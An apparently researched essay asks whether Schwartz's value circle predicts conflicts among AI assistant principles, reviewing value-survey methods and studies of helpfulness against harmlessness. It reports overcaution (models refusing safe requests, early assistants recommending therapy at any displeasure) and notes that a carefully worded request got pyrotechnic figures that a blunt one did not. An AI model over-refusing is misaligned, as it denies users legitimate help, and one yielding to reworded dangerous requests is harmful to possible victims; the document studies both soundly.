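# Does Schwartz's value circle predict the conflicts among AI assistant principles?

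## The value circle and the principles of AI assistants

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, set out the theory of basic human values in 1992 to describe what people treat as important and how those priorities fit together. Hundreds of studies have used it since. Its best-known feature is a circle that places values with similar motives side by side and values with opposing motives far apart. In recent years researchers have applied the circle to language models, the systems behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build these assistants publish standards of conduct for them, and several of the standards (help people, avoid harm, be honest, be kind) resemble values on Schwartz's list. If the resemblance goes beyond wording, the circle should give some indication of which standards will conflict.

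### Ten values in a ring

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defined values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. Values are more general than norms or attitudes, which usually concern a particular act or object. "Never read other people's letters" is a norm, and the value behind it might be respect for others or obedience. Each person ranks values against one another, and a value's relative importance is its value priority. Schwartz expected people in all cultures to recognise the same basic values because he derived them from three requirements that every human group faces: the biological needs of individuals, coordination between people, and the survival and welfare of the group.

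Schwartz identified ten values. The table lists them in order around the circle, so the last value is next to the first.

| Value | Goal | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Shared by openness to change and self-enhancement |
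| Achievement | Personal success through competence, as society judges it | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses likely to upset or harm others or to break social norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
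| Benevolence | The welfare of people with whom one is in frequent contact | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Understanding, tolerance and protection of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The four higher-order groups form two opposed pairs. Self-enhancement (the pursuit of one's own interests) is opposite self-transcendence (concern for the interests of others). Openness to change (readiness for new ideas and experiences) is opposite conservation (self-restriction, order and resistance to change). Schwartz uses achievement and benevolence, on opposite sides of the circle, as an example of conflicting values, because a person's drive for success can get in the way of helping others who need it. He uses achievement and power, which are adjacent, as an example of compatible values, because personal success tends to strengthen a person's social position.

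The lines between the ten values are conventions. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, describes the circle as a continuum of values that blend into one another, which researchers may divide into as many or as few values as suit their purpose. He and his co-authors have compared it to the circle of colours, where orange shades into yellow without a border and someone who names six colours is describing the same circle as someone who names twelve. The name of a value therefore gives limited information about a motive, since a motive near the edge of benevolence can have more in common with one just across the line than with one at the far end of benevolence.

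### The finer division of 2012

Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, used this freedom to divide the circle into 19 values instead of ten. They first looked for definitions that combined two motives, then examined maps of survey answers from 344 samples in 83 countries. Items that respondents rate alike lie close together on these maps, so a value that combines two motives should appear as two clusters. Finally, they gave a new questionnaire to 6,059 people in ten countries. The answers supported distinguishing all 19 values and mostly supported their predicted order.

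Only five of the splits matter for AI assistants:

- Benevolence divides into caring (devotion to the welfare of the members of one's own group) and dependability (being a reliable and trustworthy member of it).
- Universalism divides into concern (equality, justice and protection for all people), tolerance of those who differ from oneself, and protection of nature.
- Conformity divides into interpersonal conformity, the avoidance of upsetting or harming other people, and compliance with rules.
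- Security divides into one's own safety and the stability of the wider society.
- Self-direction divides into freedom of thought and freedom of action.

Interpersonal conformity is the conservation value closest to self-transcendence. Only humility, which Schwartz and colleagues added on the border, lies between it and the caring part of benevolence. Conformity and benevolence can be hard to tell apart in outward behaviour. *Basic Human Values* separates them by motive. People who cooperate out of benevolence have an inner reason to do so, whereas those who cooperate out of conformity want to avoid bad consequences for themselves. By Schwartz's definitions, as reproduced in *Towards Socially Intelligent Agents with Mental State Transition and Human Utility* (2021), either value or both may motivate the same helpful act.

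Some parts of the circle are less certain than others. Schwartz and colleagues found little evidence that dependability is a separate value. In about half the samples that had answered an earlier questionnaire, benevolence and universalism swapped places, which put universalism next to conformity and benevolence next to self-direction. The values may also be unevenly spaced, so a value may not always conflict most with the one drawn directly opposite it. One can place a motive in a region of the circle with some confidence, but hardly at an exact angle.

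### What developers ask of an assistant

An assistant principle is a standard of conduct that a developer sets for an AI assistant. The most influential short list comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), in which Amanda Askell and colleagues proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant does what the user has asked, and does it well. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023), a survey of the goals that researchers set for large models, defines the other two. An honest model provides true information and is candid about its own knowledge and capabilities. A harmless model does not discriminate or offend, and it refuses dangerous requests even when this leaves the user unsatisfied, so being harmless can make it less helpful.

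Developers have since written much longer documents. Anthropic published a first "constitution" for its AI model Claude in May 2023. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes it as a set of short rules in the form "please choose the response that is ...", which a second AI model applied when it judged Claude's draft answers in training. Anthropic took the rules from sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In January 2026 the company published a successor, written primarily by Askell, which runs to 79 pages according to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026). In the new document Anthropic favours broad values and good judgment over fixed rules, but still sets priorities. In the passage that *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reprints, it asks Claude to be "broadly safe", meaning not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI, and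 to put this above its broader ethical principles for the present period of AI development. This kind of safety is narrower than harmlessness. The constitution treats harm to society as a separate ground for refusal, under which Claude should decline to help concentrate power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

OpenAI sets out principles for its own models in the Model Spec. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the principles in the version of 12 February 2025. Maximising "helpfulness and freedom for our users" and minimising harm are separate entries. The principles under honesty are not to lie, not to be sycophantic (flattering users or telling them what they want to hear) and to express uncertainty. Kindness appears under being approachable, along with empathy and avoiding condescension. Kindness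 is therefore a fourth standard alongside the original three of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it might conflict with the rule against flattery.

### Where the principles seem to belong

A placement assigns an assistant principle to a position on the value circle. The usual placement matches each principle to the value whose definition it seems to fit. Helping users, being honest with them and treating them kindly all look like benevolence, the concern for people one deals with directly. Avoiding harm looks like universalism, which extends protection to everybody, because a dangerous answer may hurt people the assistant never deals with. On this reading, all four principles fall under two adjacent values within self-transcendence.

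For two of the principles, helpfulness and honesty, there is better support than a resemblance between definitions. The Schwartz Value Survey, his original questionnaire, lists 57 items, each a short term with an explanatory phrase in parentheses. Respondents pick their most and least important values, then rate the others from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The benevolence items include "helpful (working for the welfare of others)" and "honest (genuine, sincere)". *Decision Support System for Technology Opportunity Discovery* (2026) reprints both with Schwartz's descriptions, and *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026) gives the same wording. Respondents also treat the two as closely related. Within the benevolence region of their maps, Schwartz and colleagues found that "helpful", "honest" and "forgiving" consistently separated from "responsible"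 and "loyal", and they labelled the first three caring. If an assistant's helpfulness and honesty are what people rate under those words, they are about as close to each other as two principles can be.

That condition is open to doubt, especially for honesty. "Genuine, sincere" describes a quality of character, while the assistant principle also covers factual accuracy and candour about what the system cannot do. Schwartz's later 40-item questionnaire measures benevolence through helping, responding to needs, forgiving and loyalty, and has no item on honesty. *EAVIT* (2025), a paper on detecting values in written arguments, uses a labelling scheme that groups "be honest" with "be helpful", "be forgiving" and "be loving", but gives the search for truth and unbiased thinking a separate label, "universalism: objectivity". Both labels still fall within self-transcendence.

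Only the definition of caring supports placing kindness under benevolence, because no benevolence item in the survey uses the word "kindness". Politeness, which people easily mistake for kindness, is an item under conformity. Harmlessness could also belong under conformity, because interpersonal conformity is defined as avoiding upsetting or harming others.

### What researchers have mapped so far

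No published work appears to map each of the assistant principles to Schwartz's ten values. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* lists "helpful, honest and harmless" and Schwartz's theory as different classes of value principle, but does not map one to the other.

The closest study is *Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023), although it labelled replies rather than principles. The researchers took 2,500 questions that testers had written to provoke harmful answers, with two model replies to each. OpenAI's GPT-4 marked whether each reply supported, opposed or had no bearing on each of 58 value items. The researchers ran it with five differently worded instructions and kept the majority verdict. Three annotators with degrees in psychology then corrected the cases where the five runs disagreed most. Each reply received a score of −1, 0 or 1 for each of the ten basic values. For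 example, one question was how much a hitman costs. A reply that warned that hiring one is illegal and suggested where to get help received +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. A reply that quoted prices received +1 for achievement and −1 for conformity and security.

Most safe replies aligned with security, conformity, benevolence and universalism. This only partly supports the usual placement of harmlessness, because the first two values belong to conservation and the last two to self-transcendence. The achievement label on the compliant reply fits the usual placement of helpfulness even less well. However, all the questions came from adversarial tests, so we can learn little from them about help with ordinary requests. The labels are also rough. In a check on 200 samples, agreement between GPT-4 runs with different prompts was around 0.65 for single items and 0.72 for the ten values,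 similar to or better than agreement among the human annotators.

Chiu and colleagues sorted the principles into 16 classes of their own, which were only inspired by theories of human values, including Schwartz's. They put helpfulness to users under Care and Freedom, and minimising harm under Protection. They put "do not lie" under Truthfulness, Privacy, Communication and Protection, and "be kind" under Care, Equal Treatment, Truthfulness and Respect. Kindness therefore shares a class with helpfulness (Care) and another with honesty (Truthfulness), while helpfulness and minimising harm share none. But the 16 classes have no order, and one cannot infer from them how likely two principles are to conflict.

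*Value Imprint* (2024), an audit of training data, gives a further reason not to rely too heavily on the word "helpful". It annotated 6,501 preferences from the data Anthropic released for training helpful and harmless assistants, again with its own categories. "Information seeking" accounted for 36.96%, "wisdom/knowledge" for 30.75%, and "empathy and helpfulness" for 6.09%. Much of what the data reward is the supply of information, which may or may not be work for someone's welfare.

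Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, instead matched helpful, honest and harmless with beneficence, fidelity and non-maleficence, three duties from the moral philosopher W. D. Ross. They used Schwartz's values separately. Ross's duties are prima facie, meaning that each one holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in a given case. His list has no spatial structure like Schwartz's circle, and any two duties on it may conflict. A conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is therefore not unusual on Ross's account.

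### The puzzle

Helpfulness often conflicts with harmlessness, and honesty with kindness. These are among the best-known conflicts in the conduct of assistants, but they are surprising only when the principles are placed on Schwartz's circle. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether language models contain a structure like Schwartz's, gives benevolence and universalism as its example of aligned values that reinforce each other. If the usual placement is right, helpfulness and harmlessness should be such a pair, and honesty and kindness should be closer still. Yet helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness in the hitman question, and honesty conflicts with kindness whenever a user hopes to hear that a weak manuscript is brilliant. Conflicts between neighbouring values also occur outside the conduct of assistants. For the experiment in *Right Advice,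 Wrong Reasons* (2026), researchers wanted dilemmas that cut across the circle, but they had to exclude most of their candidates because these set neighbouring values against each other.

One explanation is that the placements are wrong. Helpfulness as assistants practise it might not be benevolence, or harmlessness might belong with conformity and security. The conflicting principles would then be far apart on the circle, as the theory predicts. Another explanation is that the circle does not apply to AI. Schwartz based it on the motives of people with bodies, families and reputations, and the priorities of a model trained to follow a written specification might not be ordered that way. It is also possible that the conflicts support neither conclusion. The circle describes how people's general priorities relate, whereas an assistant faces conflicts in single situations where no available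 action fully serves both principles. Two principles may therefore be close on the circle and still conflict in a given case.

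## What the circle means by conflict

The statement that achievement conflicts with benevolence can mean three things. It can mean that, across a population, people who give achievement a high priority tend to give benevolence a low one. It can mean that one person ranks one of the two values near the top and the other near the bottom. Or it can mean that someone in a particular situation has to give up some of one value to serve the other. A lawyer whose friend calls in distress the night before a trial faces this third kind of conflict, however she or lawyers in general rank the two values.

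The familiar conflicts between assistant principles arise within a choice. They bear on Schwartz's circle because he also uses it in his own texts to describe choices, not only populations and rankings.

### What Schwartz claims

Schwartz makes all three claims about opposite values, and he treats the conflicts in people's choices as the source of the other two patterns. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), he assumes that acting on one value has consequences that may help or hinder the pursuit of others. He works out which values are likely to conflict when people pursue them at the same time, and from these conflicts he predicts how people's priorities will relate. In *Basic Human Values*, he writes that the circular structure derives from the conflicts people experience when they act on their values. Schwartz and colleagues explain that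 he originally ordered the values by the conflict or compatibility he thought people would experience if they tried to express two values "in a single decision or action". For example, defying authority expresses both self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity.

In a short introduction to the theory, Schwartz (2022) writes that people do pursue competing values, "but not in a single act". They pursue them through different acts, at different times and in different settings. The lawyer can prepare for the trial tonight and spend Sunday with her friend. She cannot serve achievement and benevolence equally tonight, but she may come close over a month.

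In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz also suggests how conflicts between acts could become settled priorities. People tend to care more about values they can easily attain and less about values they cannot pursue. For instance, people whose jobs give them freedom of choice come to care more about self-direction and less about conformity. In the same way, someone whose work never leaves time for friends might come to care less about benevolence. Power and security are exceptions, since people who suffer hardship or upheaval give them more importance than people who live in comfort.

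Neighbouring values can still conflict in a choice. Schwartz puts values side by side because they share a motive, and his 1994 article lists what each pair of neighbours has in common. Benevolence and conformity, for example, both call for behaviour that promotes close relationships. But one act can't always serve both values, even when they share a motive. Schwartz and colleagues note that the concern part of universalism differs from the dependability part of benevolence only in applying to everyone in society rather than to one's own group. That difference is enough to cause a conflict whenever something is scarce. A manager with one vacancy may have to choose between a loyal friend who needs work and a better-qualified stranger. Either decision could come from concern for others, but the manager still has to turn someone down.

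The order of the values also has bases other than conflict in action. Schwartz and colleagues name a second, which is whether a value concerns outcomes for oneself or for other people. Schwartz later added whether people pursue the value to ward off anxiety, and whether it serves self-protection or growth. Benevolence and universalism are alike in all of these respects, so there would be good reason to place them side by side even if acts that served one often worked against the other.

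One remark in the 2022 text even suggests that conflicts between neighbouring values should be easy to notice. According to Schwartz, values rarely enter awareness in everyday decisions, but they do when an action has conflicting implications for different values that a person cherishes. These are the person's high-priority values, which tend to lie close together on the circle.

### From ratings to a circle

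The standard evidence for the circle comes from surveys in which respondents rate values one at a time, without choosing between them. Schwartz argued in 1994 that ratings are better than rankings because a ranking forces a sharp preference between every two values, whereas people making a decision are usually only loosely aware that their values might contradict each other. Ratings also let someone call two values equally important. But such a survey can test his account of choices only indirectly, through the priorities that those choices are supposed to produce.

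Researchers usually centre the ratings first, which means subtracting each respondent's average rating from all of that respondent's ratings. Someone who rates benevolence 6 and power 4, with an average of 5 over all the values, gets scores of +1 and −1. So does someone who rates them 4 and 2, with an average of 3. Centring removes differences in how high people's ratings are overall and keeps their value priorities. Researchers then calculate the correlation between every two values across respondents. A positive correlation means that people who rate one value highly tend to rate the other highly too, and a negative one means that they tend to rate it low. Multidimensional scaling turns the correlations into a map like those behind the 19-value version of the circle, with highly correlated values close together. A figure called Stress measures how badly the distances on the map match the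 data, with 0 for a perfect match.

Raw ratings show much less conflict between values than centred ratings do. *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) compared the two in six samples and found that most of the raw correlations between values were positive. Among 327 British psychology students, all 45 pairs of values correlated positively, at between 0.05 and 0.66. Among 151 American adults, 76% of the pairs did, and the correlations ran from −0.24 to 0.71. People who care strongly about one value therefore do not usually reject its opposite in absolute terms. The opposition appears mainly when each value is rated relative to the person's other values.

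Raw ratings still produced a circle, because the maps depend on which correlations are higher than others, not on whether they are negative. But centred ratings fitted a perfect circle better. In the largest sample, 54,673 adults from 29 European countries, Stress for a perfect circle fell from 0.101 with raw ratings to 0.045 with centred ones. Centring also creates some negative correlation by itself, because a person's ten centred scores always add up to zero. If all ten values vary equally, the average correlation between them must be −1/9, or about −0.11. A slightly negative correlation between two centred values is therefore weak evidence that anyone experiences a conflict between them.

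Schwartz's 1994 article tested the circle on 97 samples from 44 countries. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, objected that most such tests rest on a subjective reading of maps, and that multidimensional scaling, the method that produces these maps, tends to show circles anyway. They fitted a mathematical model of a circular order to 318 tables of correlations, covering 251,239 people in 65 countries. The tables differed too much to combine, so the researchers first sorted them into eight clusters with similar patterns.

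Three clusters matched the theory well, with small deviations such as self-direction and stimulation changing places. Two others, which together contain more than a third of all respondents, clearly did not. In both, openness to change and self-enhancement lay on one side and conservation and self-transcendence on the other, so the circle had more or less collapsed into a line. Steinmetz and colleagues could not trace the failures to one region or questionnaire. Most of the tables in one failing cluster came from Eastern Europe, but Eastern European countries also appeared in a cluster closer to the predicted order. The study's method also has weaknesses, since the tables within most clusters still differed considerably and measurement error may have blurred the pattern.

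Benevolence and universalism remained on the same side even where the circle broke down, which is fairly good evidence that they belong together. Their distance from conformity and security is much less certain, and placing the assistant principle of harmlessness near conformity depends on that distance.

### Rankings within one person

A pattern across a population may not describe most of its members. A negative correlation between achievement and benevolence could come from a minority with extreme priorities, while everyone else values the two about equally. Checking this requires looking at individual profiles.

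Unfolding is a method that draws a single map with a point for each value and a point for each person, and places people close to the values they rate highly. It does not assume that the values form a circle, but if they do, a person who is close to benevolence has to be far from achievement. Someone who rated both highest and everything between them lowest would fit nowhere on the map, because no position is close to two opposite points and far from the rest.

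Borg and Bardi, working with Schwartz, first applied unfolding to centred ratings from five samples: the 327 psychology students, 69 other students in Britain, a representative sample of 2,261 British residents, the 151 American adults and 75 students in Iran. The values formed a circle in every sample, largely in the predicted order, and the map fitted most individuals well. *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, 2018) cites a study by a different team that found the same structure within individuals across 17 European countries. These findings are good evidence that the circle describes individuals' rankings as well as populations.

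When Borg and Bardi repeated the analysis with raw ratings, the map needed a third dimension. The values still formed a circle and lay almost entirely on one plane, which accounted for 97.4% of the variation in their positions in the sample of 69 students. The people were scattered above and below the plane, and their distance from it depended closely on their average rating. People therefore differ both in which values they favour and in how strongly they care about values overall. Two people may both put benevolence ahead of achievement, although one regards both as very important and the other regards neither as important.

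Coelho and colleagues also describe a possible exception. A family doctor presumably needs both achievement and benevolence to succeed, so the two values might be neighbours in a sample of family doctors. The same could be true of an AI assistant, whose job is to be good at helping people.

### Evidence from memory and behaviour

Another weakness of ratings is that people like to appear consistent. Someone who has just rated equality as very important may rate wealth lower because the two are supposed not to go together. The circle would then partly reflect people's theories about values. In *Basic human values: Inter-value structure in memory*, Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007) therefore measured how quickly people gave their ratings, because people are less likely to adjust their speed on purpose.

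Their first experiment had 44 psychology students at Cardiff University rate values in pairs, one right after the other. If two values were connected in memory, rating the first should speed up rating the second. On Schwartz's theory, both similar and opposite values should be connected, while values about a quarter of the way round the circle from each other should not be. As predicted, students rated the second value faster when it came from the same or the opposite part of the circle than when it was unrelated to the first (the curved effect of distance was significant at p < .02). However, every student saw the same 20 pairs, so the peculiarities of a few words could account for some of the effect.

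Pakizeh and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test whether similarity of meaning explained the result, and concluded that it did not. But meaning and motive are hard to separate. In seven studies with 1,086 participants in Britain and Brazil, Coelho and colleagues asked people to compare what the values meant rather than rate how important they were. In one study, 109 students rated the similarity of all 120 pairs of 16 values on a scale from 0 to 100. The maps from these studies broadly matched Schwartz's circle. So researchers can obtain something close to the circle from people's understanding of the words alone, without learning what they would give up for any of the values.

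*Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009) reports five experiments that provide the strongest evidence that opposite values affect behaviour. The first used a procedure that makes people dissatisfied with how far they hold a certain value, after which they usually rate it as more important. Among the values that the procedure had not mentioned, those with compatible motives rose in importance, those with opposing motives fell, and those at right angles on the circle stayed the same. The researchers caused these changes, so the result is more than a correlation.

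The other four experiments used priming, in which a task brings certain words to mind before researchers observe people's behaviour. Priming security made participants tidier and less curious, and priming self-direction did the reverse. The last experiment compared achievement and benevolence in 112 psychology students, according to a summary by the Common Cause Foundation, which applies research on values to social campaigns. The achievement group memorised words such as "ambitious", "capable" and "successful", then found more words in a puzzle than the control group. The benevolence group memorised benevolence words and found fewer. The achievement group was also less helpful to the experimenter, and the benevolence group more helpful.

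This result is close to Schwartz's claim about choices but does not test it directly, because the researchers studied puzzle-solving and helping as separate behaviours and did not make anyone choose between them. They also left out situations in which two compatible values would lead to different actions, so the experiments provide no evidence about conflicts between neighbouring values.

Priming research as a whole has since come under suspicion. In the RSA's *In search of a prime example* (2013), Maio and fellow psychologist Tim Kasser replied that it makes little sense to question priming effects in general, since researchers have replicated hundreds of priming studies on memory. That defence supports the response times that Pakizeh and colleagues measured more strongly than the findings on tidiness and helpfulness, because a word can bring related words to mind without changing what anyone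 does. I therefore put more weight on the experiment that changed people's values than on the four that primed them.

### The circle in numbers

Maio and colleagues note that when researchers correlate the ten values with another trait or attitude, the correlations often rise and fall around the circle like a sine wave. This suggests a simple idealisation in which the relation between two values equals the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 at 0 degrees, 0 at 90 degrees and −1 at 180 degrees. If each of the ten values takes up 36 degrees, the rule gives the following figures, measured from benevolence.

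| Steps apart | Angle | Cosine | Values at this distance from benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36° | 0.81 | Universalism, tradition |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | Self-direction, conformity |
| 3 | 108° | −0.31 | Stimulation, security |
| 4 | 144° | −0.81 | Hedonism, power |
| 5 | 180° | −1 | Achievement |

Helpfulness and harmlessness are usually placed one step apart on the circle, so they should correlate at about 0.81. Honesty and kindness both fall under benevolence, so they should correlate even more closely.

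The rule is stricter than anything Schwartz has claimed, since he told Steinmetz and colleagues that his theory states only a circular order. Equal slices also misplace conformity. Schwartz puts it in the same wedge as tradition, so conformity borders on benevolence. The slices can also mislead because two items from different values may be closer together than two items from the same value. In the angles that Pakizeh and colleagues used, "obedient" (conformity) and "helpful" (benevolence) are 41 degrees apart, while "broad-minded" and "social justice" (both universalism) are 45 degrees apart.

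Measured correlations between opposite values are also far from −1. In the three clusters that matched the theory well, Steinmetz and colleagues estimated the correlation between opposite points at between −0.20 and 0.04. They suspect that habits such as agreeing with every item raise these correlations. The cosine rule can only apply to centred ratings anyway, because the ten correlations it predicts for any value, including the value's correlation of 1 with itself, add up to zero. The rule is most useful as a guide to which pairs should correlate more strongly than others.

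### When priorities do not settle a choice

When two values are highly correlated, most people give them similar importance, and someone who cares equally about two things cannot choose between them by importance. A short calculation, which does not come from a published study, illustrates the size of this effect.

Suppose that two values have the same average importance across a population, and that the ratings of each vary with a standard deviation of s. Call the difference between one person's two ratings the priority gap. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so if the ratings correlate at r, the variance of the gap is

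s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r).

For neighbouring values with r = 0.8, the variance of the gap is 0.4s² and the standard deviation is 0.63s. For values on nearly opposite sides of the circle, with r = −0.8, the variance is 3.6s² and the standard deviation is 1.90s, so the typical gap is three times as wide. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, about 57% of people have a gap of less than 0.5s between the neighbours, and about 21% have one that small between the distant values.

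Less extreme correlations weaken the effect but do not remove it. With the highest and lowest raw correlations among the American adults, 0.71 and −0.24, the standard deviations of the gap are 0.76s and 1.57s, so the gap is still typically about twice as wide for the distant pair. Centring does not change any individual's gap, since it subtracts the same number from both ratings. The assumption of equal averages matters more, because if nearly everyone rated benevolence well above universalism, they could usually settle a conflict between the two by their priorities, however high the correlation.

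The second experiment by Pakizeh and colleagues tested the same idea on people. They asked 52 students which of two values was more important and measured how long each answer took. They expected students to take longer to choose between similar values than between opposite ones, because similar values tend to have similar importance. The results matched this prediction, and response times depended on the angle between the values. Opposite values, which the theory describes as being in conflict, were therefore easier to choose between.

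The psychologist Philip Tetlock reached a related conclusion without using the circle. In his value pluralism model, which he developed in the 1980s to explain how people reason about political issues, conflict is sharpest between values that a person ranks high and nearly equal. Someone who cares little about either benevolence or universalism also ranks them nearly equal, but will not agonise over a choice between them. Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle are more likely to be ranked nearly equal, and Tetlock's model adds the condition that both matter to the person.

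The two theories are compatible because Schwartz's is about which values tend to conflict when people act, and Tetlock's is about how hard it is to decide between conflicting values. Someone who clearly prefers achievement to benevolence may face many conflicts between them but resolve each one quickly, while someone devoted to both benevolence and universalism may face fewer conflicts but find them much harder to resolve.

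Decisions depend on how much is at stake for each value as well as on its priority, and the stakes vary from case to case. Someone who cares equally about friends and strangers will still miss lunch with a friend to pull a stranger out of a river. When two values have similar priority, choosing between them is difficult mainly if the stakes are similar too.

Developers come close to deliberately creating Tetlock's conditions when they ask an assistant to give high priority to helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and kindness all at once. This is likely to produce hard cases between the principles, even if they all belong in self-transcendence. Such cases would count against the placements, or against using the circle for AI, if models that gave one principle high priority tended to give its supposed neighbour low priority, or if neighbours clashed more often than opposites across a fair sample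 of situations.

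## Helpful against harmless

Developers have trained assistants to be both helpful and harmless for years, and they measure both harmful replies to dangerous requests and refusals of safe ones. These measurements let researchers check whether the two principles behave like neighbours on the circle. They also show how much of the conflict comes from the principles and how much from how developers train and test for them.

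### One request, many askers

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe a user who wants to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge electrically from a distance. The user asks for the electrical specifications and the chance of a misfire. The material is common in fireworks, so the user may be preparing a display, but may also be building a bomb. Researchers use the term "dual-use" for requests that have both legitimate and dangerous uses.

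An assistant that was only helpful would supply the figures and one that was only harmless would refuse, but a reply in between is also possible.

| Reply | Fireworks technician | Person building a bomb | Possible victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Gets the figures | Gets the figures | At greater risk |
| Refusal | Gets nothing | Gets nothing | Safer, unless the figures are easy to find elsewhere |
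| General guidance without figures | Learns which standards apply and where to look | Gets little of use | About as safe as after a refusal |

No single reply is best for both the technician and the possible victims, so this is a conflict in a choice. o3, an OpenAI model trained to either comply or refuse, gave the full answer, but it refused when the researchers asked for the same information more bluntly. A bomber who worded the request carefully could therefore have got the figures, and a technician who asked clumsily could have been refused. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained by a newer method, withheld the figures but pointed to fireworks standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier.

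### Training for one principle at a time

The classic evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness trade off comes from Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of human judgments for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For the first, crowdworkers asked a model for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful of two replies. For the second, they tried to provoke harmful replies, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used the judgments to train preference models, which score replies by how well people would like them. Developers then train the assistant to produce high-scoring replies.

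To measure the trade-off, Bai and colleagues trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix in steps of 10% from only helpfulness judgments to only harmlessness judgments. Models trained on only one kind did far worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would pick the right reply about half the time, so these models had learned to prefer the wrong replies. For example, a model that has learned to score compliance highly would prefer a reply that helps with a robbery to one that refuses.

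Training on both kinds of judgment solved much of this problem, especially for large models. When the researchers made harmlessness errors count ten times as much in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones.

Many early versions of the assistants trained on these scores still recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this to the data. A flat refusal is easy to learn and scores well on harmful requests, whereas being helpful takes skill. And because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful reply, the model could learn what to avoid but not how to respond well to a harmful request. The researchers wanted the assistant to act more like a hostage negotiator, explaining the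 problem with a request and trying to talk the person out of it.

Training on one principle made models worse at the other, much as raising the importance of one value in Maio and colleagues' participants lowered the importance of opposing values. But the harmlessness data came from people who were trying to get harmful help, so the researchers tested the models where the principles were most likely to conflict. Benevolence and universalism would also look like opposites if researchers studied them only in people choosing between a friend and a stranger.

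Using the same data, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found more mixed results in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 small preference models on helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Harmlessness can become a crude principle when it stands alone. On XSTest, a benchmark that pairs unsafe questions with safe ones that resemble them, the harmless-only models picked the right reply 98.7% of the time when it was a refusal and 5.8% of the time when it was an answer.

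Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that joint training often produces worse models than training on one principle, but the loss in helpfulness looks small in their figures. Across their 17 helpfulness tests, accuracy averages 51.3% for the helpful-only models and 50.3% for the jointly trained ones. The jointly trained models fell well short mainly on tests in which a polished reply misses the instruction. The harmless-only models did best on those tests, scoring 74% on one of them, against 23% for the helpful-only models. Harmlessness training improved performance on some tests of helpfulness, although the harmless-only models may simply have rated plainer replies higher.

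The study also found that the two principles shared nearly half of their associated neurons. When the researchers replaced the activity of these shared neurons in a jointly trained model with activity from a helpful-only model, its judgments moved in one direction, and activity from a harmless-only model moved them in the other. This shows competition inside small models, but Bai and colleagues had already warned that results from small models can be misleading about large ones.

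### Refusing the wrong requests

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. If it were simply a side effect of avoiding harm, models that refused more harmless requests would also comply with fewer dangerous ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested this on 21 open-weight models. Their results for five of them on one benchmark show how widely the two rates vary.

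| Model | Safe requests refused | Unsafe replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03. This is the closest counterpart so far to the surveys behind Schwartz's circle, with models in place of people. Models that did well on helpfulness should also do well on harmlessness if the two were neighbours on the circle, and badly if they were opposites, but neither pattern appeared.

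This is weak evidence, however. With 21 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41. The failure rates also reflect competence, not just priorities. Airavata does badly on both tests, presumably because it is poor at recognising which requests are dangerous, and models like it can hide a trade-off among more capable ones. Researchers reduce a similar problem in human ratings by centring them, but this doesn't work for failure rates on only two tests.

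A trade-off does appear among the best models in the table, Falcon, Qwen and DeepSeek. No other model there beats any of these three on both refusals of safe requests and unsafe replies. Qwen's rate of refusing safe requests is almost nine percentage points lower than Falcon's, and its rate of unsafe replies is only 0.16 points higher. DeepSeek's refusal rate is another half a point lower than Qwen's, but its rate of unsafe replies is almost 30 points higher. A developer can therefore remove most over-refusal with little increase in unsafe replies, but trying to remove the last of it may increase them greatly.

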